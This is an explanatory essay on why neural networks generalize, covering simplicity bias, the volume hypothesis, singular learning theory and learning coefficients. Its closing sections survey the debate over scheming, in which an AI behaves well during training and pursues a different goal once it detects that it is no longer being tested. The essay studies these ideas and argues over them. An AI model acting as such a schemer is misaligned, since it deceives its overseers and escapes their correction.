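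Mingard and colleagues also predicted the complexity of the functions that trained networks find. A function that is wrong on a share ε of all inputs fits *m* random examples with a probability of about (1 − ε)*ᵐ*. For each level of complexity, they calculated this probability from the best few functions and multiplied it by the probability that a random network produces a function of that complexity. The predictions closely matched the results of training in both regimes. This is a coarser test than predicting individual functions, and it used a small network.

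On MNIST and CIFAR10, too, a larger weight spread or more layers in the chaotic regime led to worse generalization. But the weight spread also affects where SGD starts and how its steps behave, so the image experiments alone can't show that the prior is responsible. The evidence is stronger for the seven-input network, where the prior and the data were enough to predict the result.

### When the target is not simple

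In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for practical tasks where the bias does harm. They had an algorithm design an activation function for each dataset. The algorithm repeatedly trained a network in the usual way, tested it on held-out data, and adjusted the shape of the activation function to improve the result.

For image classification, the algorithm improved little on ReLU, and when it started from ReLU it arrived at a smooth version that many networks already use. The gains were much larger on other tasks. On 16 datasets of spreadsheet-like tables, ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. Networks with the new activation functions did as well as the trees. In such data, a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly, and a network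 biased towards smooth functions has difficulty learning this. On 22 arithmetic and similar tasks, a single activation function designed for all of them raised average accuracy from 19.9% to 61.5%.

The networks compared differed only in their activation function, which supports the view that much of the bias comes from the network's design. Training also affected which features the networks used. Teney and colleagues combined a digit and a photograph into one image, where either was enough to predict the label. ReLU networks relied on the digit and ignored the photograph. A suitable activation function shifted the preference towards the photograph, but with enough training these networks also came to rely mainly on the simpler digit.

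Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, raises a more general objection and applies it to the 2025 paper by Mingard and colleagues. Every workable learning method must make assumptions that suit some data and not others, and a prior is one way to make them. Calling the prior a preference for simplicity does not justify it, because any prior favours short descriptions in some code, namely the code that gives shorter descriptions to more probable outcomes. On this view, researchers who discover the bias of neural networks still need to find out which data it suits.

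Mingard and colleagues accept the premise, since they attribute the success of neural networks to the bias and structured data together. Without training a network, one can also use *P*(*S*) to check whether the prior matches the data. For the image datasets, *P*(*S*) is many orders of magnitude higher with the real labels than with randomized ones. So the prior suits these data, although this doesn't explain why real-world data are like that.

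### The volume hypothesis

According to the volume hypothesis, trained networks generalize well mainly because most parameter settings that fit the training data do. If so, guess and check should generalize about as well as SGD. Chiang and colleagues, who proposed the hypothesis in 2022, reported that it did. Peleg and Hein (2024) found that it did worse, and attributed the earlier result to how the networks were initialized and how the error was scaled. In their experiments, wider networks improved the results of SGD but not of guess and check. They had to use two classes and at most 32 training examples, because the number of draws needed rises steeply with more data.

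Yang and colleagues (2026) avoided this limit by using methods that physicists use to simulate molecules. They estimated how much of the parameter space corresponds to each combination of training and test performance. Among parameter settings with low training error, the most common test performance was often as good as or better than that of carefully tuned SGD. Pakman and colleagues, who describe both studies, note that in one of Yang's examples this advantage disappeared once the network was wide enough.

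Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) that the answer can depend on a network's shape. They studied matrix factorization, a simplified model in which the network is a product of weight matrices, optionally with activation functions between them. The task is to reconstruct a table of numbers from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of the entries. This is possible only because the table has a simple structure. In the simplest case, called rank one, each entry is the product of a number for its row and a number for its column.

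As the network gets wider, the entries of a randomly drawn table become more like independent random numbers. The measurements then give no information about the rest of the table, and guess and check does no better than a draw that ignores the data. Gradient descent from small starting weights still succeeds, at least in the two-layer case without activation functions, where this has been proved. As the network gets deeper, by contrast, the chance that guess and check fails shrinks towards zero, because a product of many random matrices is close to rank one, and the task calls for tables of this kind.

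The result on width holds for activation functions such as tanh, where reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output. It doesn't show that guess and check fails for every wide network. A wide random network applied to images tends to give similar outputs for similar images, so the labels of some images carry information about the labels of others.

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the experiments gave conflicting results because they used different amounts of data. They studied networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each restricted to 1 or −1, on tasks with ten classes. Their algorithm moves through the possible settings by flipping a few weights at a time, and it avoids levels of accuracy that it has already visited often. How strongly it must avoid each level to visit them all equally shows how many settings that level contains. The table gives test accuracy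 on MNIST for their basic network. The second column is the most common test accuracy among settings that fit all the training images, which is what guess and check would most likely achieve.

| Training images | Guess and check | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

Gradient descent here uses all the training images at every step, unlike SGD. Gradient descent's lead over guess and check falls from 30 percentage points to 13.5, and SGD's falls from 27 to 7. The gaps also narrowed overall, though not always steadily, for a deeper network, a wider network and on Fashion-MNIST. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the training method matters most when data are scarce and that the network's design matters more as the amount of data grows.

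The gap narrows partly because there is less room for improvement at high accuracy. Guess and check makes 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so by this measure the advantage of gradient descent grows. The advantage of SGD still shrinks, from 1.6 times to 1.4. The experiment does not show what happens with the much larger datasets and continuous weights of ordinary networks. The longest run, with 600 images, took 645 hours.

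The bias of random parameters still accounts for much of the network's accuracy on new images. A typical parameter setting that fits 600 images labels 75% of new ones correctly, compared with 10% by chance. Training improves accuracy further, and the bias does not explain that improvement. This fits a distinction that Mingard and colleagues drew in 2025. They attribute the fact that large networks generalize at all largely to the prior, and treat why some networks and training methods do better than others as a separate question.

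### Gradient descent and evolutionary search

Guess and check draws a new set of random parameters on each try. Evolution and gradient descent both make small changes to what is already there, but they find improvements in different ways. In evolution, mutation must first produce a useful variant, so common phenotypes tend to appear earlier than rare ones, an effect called the arrival of the frequent.

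The waiting-time argument from evolution does not carry over directly to gradient descent, which calculates each small change instead of waiting for a random one. Gradient descent can therefore reach regions that random changes would almost never find. In experiments by Pakman and colleagues, networks trained on 30 images were far more accurate than almost all the other parameter settings that fit the same images.

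Evolution and gradient descent become more alike when mutations are very small. If many slightly different variants compete and the better ones leave more offspring, the population's average moves roughly along the gradient. Larger mutations can jump across a region where every small change makes things worse. Gradient descent can do this only by taking large steps.

The size of a region can still influence gradient descent through the starting point. Each solution has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training leads to it, and a random start is more likely to fall in a large basin. Valle Pérez and colleagues expect functions with a high prior probability to have large basins. The two can differ, however, because the prior depends on how many settings compute a function, while the basin contains every setting that leads to it, including those that initially compute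 something else.

Valle Pérez and colleagues also point out that networks trained without gradients generalize well. Some of these training methods imitate evolution by mutating the parameters and keeping the best networks. Their success shows that generalization does not require gradients, but not that guess and check would do equally well, because these methods also improve networks step by step and need not sample evenly from the parameters that fit the data.

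## How is the idea used in singular learning theory and in arguments about AI goals?

Singular learning theory also starts from the fact that many parameter settings can give the same function. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators developed it over the past two decades as a theory of Bayesian learning, the kind that guess and check carries out. Classical statistics assumes that any change in a model's parameters changes its predictions. This is true of a straight line, where each combination of slope and intercept gives a different line, but not of a neural network. For example, doubling the weights and threshold that feed a ReLU unit and halving its outgoing weights does not change the output. Models with such redundancy are called "singular".

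### The learning coefficient

Let *L*(*w*) be the loss, or average error, of a model with parameters *w*, and let *w*\* be a setting where the loss is at a minimum. Write *V*(ε) for the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of that minimum. When ε is small,

$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda},$$

apart from a logarithmic factor in some cases. Here *c* is a constant, and the exponent λ is the learning coefficient. The lower λ is, the more slowly the volume shrinks as ε gets smaller.

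Two losses, each with a single parameter, show the difference. If the loss is *w*², it stays within ε when *w* lies between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2), so the volume (here a length) is 2ε^(1/2) and λ = 1/2. If the loss is *w*⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4) and λ = 1/4. At ε = 10⁻⁸ the lengths are 0.0002 and 0.02, so the second is 100 times the first. At ε = 10⁻⁴ it is only ten times the first.

If a model has *d* parameters and its loss rises quadratically in every direction, λ = *d*/2. Redundant parameters make λ smaller. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, an interview by Filan (2024), Murfet, a mathematician, gives the example of a model with ten parameters whose loss is a sum of only eight squares. Two parameters then have no effect on the loss, so λ is 4 instead of 5.

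The learning coefficient matters because it affects which solutions are probable after a Bayesian learner has seen the data. For any small region of parameter space, the free energy is minus the logarithm of the region's weight in the posterior, so lower free energy means higher probability. Watanabe's formula for it is

$$F_n\approx nL+\lambda\log n,$$

where *n* is the number of training examples, *L* is the loss per example at the best setting in the region, and λ is that setting's learning coefficient. Roughly speaking, *n* examples cannot distinguish between settings whose losses differ by less than 1/*n*. The region's weight is therefore about e^(−*nL*) times the volume of settings within 1/*n* of the best one, which is proportional to *n*^(−λ). Taking minus the logarithm gives the two terms.

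The first term grows faster, so more data can change which region is favoured. Suppose one region has a loss of 0.51 and λ = 10, and another has a loss of 0.50 and λ = 50. The more redundant region has the lower free energy up to about 43,000 examples, after which the more accurate region does. Murfet expects learning to proceed partly through such jumps between regions. He and his colleagues found four or five stages in the training of language models with three million parameters, though most of these stages were hard to see in the loss curve. But he stresses that the theory concerns Bayesian learning, and that nobody has justified extending it to SGD.

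### Neutral sets and learning coefficients

A neutral set in parameter space contains every setting that computes a given function, wherever it lies, and its size does not depend on any data. The learning coefficient λ describes the surroundings of one solution to a given problem as the amount of data grows. It is also an exponent rather than a volume, so a region with a low λ but a very small *c* can be smaller than a competing region at any realistic ε.

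Murfet argues that the kind and amount of redundancy vary from one solution to another, and that much of it is not symmetry. This is his reply to a possible objection that the basic idea doesn't need algebraic geometry, the branch of mathematics Watanabe used. According to the objection, Bayes' rule already gives larger regions more weight, and obvious redundancies, such as rescaling a ReLU unit, are symmetries that can be factored out. Murfet grants that a theory of those symmetries alone would be a boring technicality.

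The loss *w*₁²*w*₂² is a simple example. It is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so its minima form a cross. At the centre, either parameter can change without raising the loss, but changing both raises it. If both parameters lie between 0 and 1, the area with a loss below 10⁻⁸ is about 0.001, ten times the area for the single valley *w*₁². The exponent is 1/2 in both cases, and the factor of ten comes from a logarithm that the volume law above omits. Curvature, the usual tool for measuring valleys, can't measure the volume around the centre because it is zero there in every direction. Watanabe used a theorem from algebraic geometry to show that the volume law also holds at such crossings if the loss is sufficiently smooth. The exact exponents and the proof require this geometry, but the general point that redundancy makes a solution more probable does not.

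### Redundancy and short descriptions

λ depends on how well a solution tolerates small mistakes, not only on the length of its shortest description, as Murfet argues in the interview and in *Simple versus Short* (2024). A longer set of instructions that tolerates mistakes can therefore have a lower λ than a short set that one small mistake would ruin. In the sum-of-squares example, λ nearly matches description length because it is half the number of parameters that must be specified.

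Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, work this out for Turing machines, idealized computers that follow a table of rules. A second machine simulates the first by reading its table, with some chance of misreading each entry. These chances vary continuously, so each ordinary program is a point in a continuous parameter space and has a learning coefficient, λ. If a program still gives the right answer after any single error in a set of *d* entries, λ for those entries is at most *d*/4, half the value for a bowl-shaped minimum.

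One of their programs checks whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. Of the 30 possible changes to a single entry in its table, 24 never affect the answer on strings of one or two letters. The loss curves upwards in only four of the 30 dimensions. This resembles mutational robustness in RNA, where many changes to the sequence leave the fold intact.

Two programs that compute the same function can therefore have different learning coefficients, and with enough data a Bayesian learner will favour the one with the lower value. A prior over functions does not distinguish between them. However, λ depends on the simulating machine and on how it reads the table. Changing the programming language changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, but Murfet and Troiani know of no similar guarantee for λ. It is also not known whether training neural networks favours error correction. A discussion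 of *Simple versus Short* suggests the "backup heads" of language models as a possible example.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless proves an exact link between λ and one kind of description length. In its setup, a sender transmits a dataset by first describing a model and then using it to encode the data. If the model can match the true source of the data, some code of this type needs only about λ log *n* more than the shortest possible average length. This code gives shorter descriptions to models that occupy more parameter volume. Because the code is built from the network's own bias, the theorem does not show that the solution would have a short description in an ordinary programming language. Sterkenburg's objection that any prior favours short descriptions in some code also applies here.

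Urdshals and colleagues also tested a practical form of compression, which rounds each parameter to one of a limited number of values. A rough argument suggests that keeping the added loss below ε takes about

$$\frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

bits per parameter, so halving λ halves the bits. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared versions saved at different points in training. Versions with a higher estimated λ tolerated less rounding, and over a large part of training the relationship was almost perfectly linear (R² = 0.98). This is weaker evidence than the number suggests, because both quantities rise during training and would be correlated for that reason alone. The estimates of λ are also sensitive to technical settings, and nobody knows the true values for models of this size.

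### Measuring the volume around a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, directly estimate the volume of the neighbourhood around a trained network in which its predictions stay nearly the same. They pick a random direction in parameter space, search for the distance at which the predictions change by more than a small set amount, and repeat this in many directions. They weight the volume by the distribution of the random starting parameters, so the result estimates the chance that a random draw lands in that neighbourhood.

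A few very flat directions contain most of the volume, and random directions almost always miss them, so the simple estimate is likely to be too small by millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by using information from the training algorithm to sample flatter directions more often, but they do not know how close their estimate is to the true value.

For a Pythia model with 31 million parameters, they estimate a chance of one in 10^360,000,000, or nearly 12 factors of ten per parameter. They also trained an image classifier to fit its training data while doing badly on a separate set of images. It generalized worse than a normally trained network and ended up with a smaller volume, as the volume hypothesis predicts. But its volume was larger for much of training and became smaller only when the network began to overfit. The comparison supports a link between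 volume and generalization, but it does not show that SGD finds good solutions because of their volume.

One result fits poorly with singular learning theory. As Scherlis and Belrose allowed less change in the network's predictions, the volume shrank roughly as it would for a bowl with no flat directions, with an exponent of *d*/2. They suspect that this happened either because their criterion requires similar predictions and not just low loss, or because weighting by the starting distribution hides the flat directions.

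Flat regions also partly resemble the connected neutral networks of biology. A population can drift a long way through sequence space while its phenotype stays the same, and researchers have found paths of low loss between separately trained neural networks. But all members of a neutral network share one phenotype, while the neural networks along a low-loss path may compute different functions, because they only need to do well on the data.

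### Do simple functions imply simple goals?

Some researchers have used the preference for simplicity to predict what goals an advanced AI would have. Their main concern is scheming, or deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well during training only because this helps it pursue a different goal later.

Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, concedes that the biases of machine learning are poorly understood and therefore considers two scenarios. In one, the outcome depends heavily on the order in which a model learns things. In the other, training reliably finds whatever its biases favour, which he takes to be some mixture of simplicity and speed. For this scenario, which resembles guess and check, he compares three kinds of model that would all do well in training:

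- Models with exactly the intended goal built in. There is essentially one of these.
- Models that locate the intended goal within their knowledge of the world. They can do this in several ways.
- Schemers, which can have almost any long-term goal.

The more models there are of one kind, the fewer bits it takes to specify one of them, so by this measure schemers are the simplest. A preference for speed makes them less likely, because scheming takes extra computation.

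In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, a section of his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith complains that discussions of simplicity are often vague about what it means and how SGD selects for it. Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write an algorithm. To connect simplicity with training, Carlsmith cites Mingard and colleagues. He also describes a looser argument that he finds more convincing than a strict count. The argument is that there seem to be many ways for training to produce a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless something rules it out.

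In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) object that the same reasoning would rule out ordinary generalization. They cite a network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible problems that add two numbers of up to four digits. Almost all functions that fit those 992 problems give wrong answers to most of the others, so counting functions would lead one to expect failure, yet the network generalized. They conclude that a large number of possible schemers is no reason to expect one, and put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

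Hubinger replied that they should have counted programs or parameter settings instead, because a simple function has many more of them than a complex one. *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?* illustrates this with a program of 1,000 bits. Adding code that never runs can turn it into any of nearly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different 2,000-bit programs, all with the same output. A program that memorizes its data needs more of the 2,000 bits, so it has fewer such variants. Likewise, in Fink's small network, the constant functions have the most parameter settings.

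This reply preserves counting as a method but makes the conclusion about schemers harder to reach, because one would have to know how many parameter settings lead to each possible goal, not just how many goals there are. Hubinger accepts that the right count would be over the parameters of real networks, and that nobody understands those networks well enough to do it.

The two sides also disagree about what existing experiments show. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay cites a game-playing AI trained to collect a coin at the right-hand end of each level. It learned to go right and ignore the coin, but moving the coin in a few percent of the training games corrected this. Steven Byrnes answers that good generalization in systems that cannot scheme is only weak evidence about systems that can. A system able to scheme would collect the coin in every training game, whatever its goal, so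 more varied games would not expose it.

The results on random networks do not settle the dispute, because they concern the complexity of a whole function, and a goal is at most a small part of what determines that function. Choosing one concept out of a million takes about 20 bits. If each bit halves the probability, a goal that is 20 bits simpler is about a million times as likely. With the slope of 0.32 that Dingle and colleagues calculated for RNA, it is only about 84 times as likely. Even that factor is not guaranteed, because the simplicity bound is only an upper limit on probability.

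Networks also do not always favour functions with short programs; the parity function is one exception. Belrose and Pope make a related argument against scheming. They argue that networks tend towards functions whose outputs change little when the input changes a little, while a schemer must change its behaviour drastically on a subtle cue that it is no longer being tested. This gives some reason to doubt that networks will scheme, but not a strong one, because language models already have to respond sharply to small changes, such as an added "not" in a question.

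Scale is another problem, because the closest tests of whether training follows the prior used networks with seven inputs or datasets of a few hundred images. In large language models, much of the training that shapes goals starts after the network has learned from vast amounts of text. The relevant prior is then the distribution of behaviours near that trained network, which may differ greatly from the prior under random parameters.

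Singular learning theory bears on the question in principle. If a schemer and an honest model predict the training data equally well, the one with the lower learning coefficient has the lower free energy once there is enough data. But we can't tell from the theory which one that would be. In Filan's interview, Murfet says Hubinger's concern is a good reason for experiments, and Belrose and Pope are right to warn against overconfidence. He thinks it is wrong to treat the bias as a preference for short descriptions.

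### If the map matters more than the search

Another argument about AI goals compares training with evolution. Natural selection favoured reproduction, yet people use contraception, so training might also produce goals that differ from the intended one. If the parameter-function map largely determined the result of training, the details of the search would matter less, and so would any similarity between SGD and natural selection. It would matter more how the parameter-function map compares with the genotype-phenotype map, including which goals are common among parameters that do well in training and which are common among genomes that reproduce well. A bias towards simplicity in both maps would not make the same goals common, because what counts as simple depends on the map.

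The experiments so far do not show such dominance, since gradient descent still generalized clearly better than guess and check on MNIST.

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argues that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour. Murfet restates this concern about goals without relying on evolution. In Murfet's version, some patterns, such as arithmetic, help to explain a huge variety of data, so a network may learn them more robustly than the behaviour that developers add through later training. That behaviour could then be the first thing to fail when circumstances change. Murfet regards it as an open theoretical question whether networks learn such widespread patterns more deeply.
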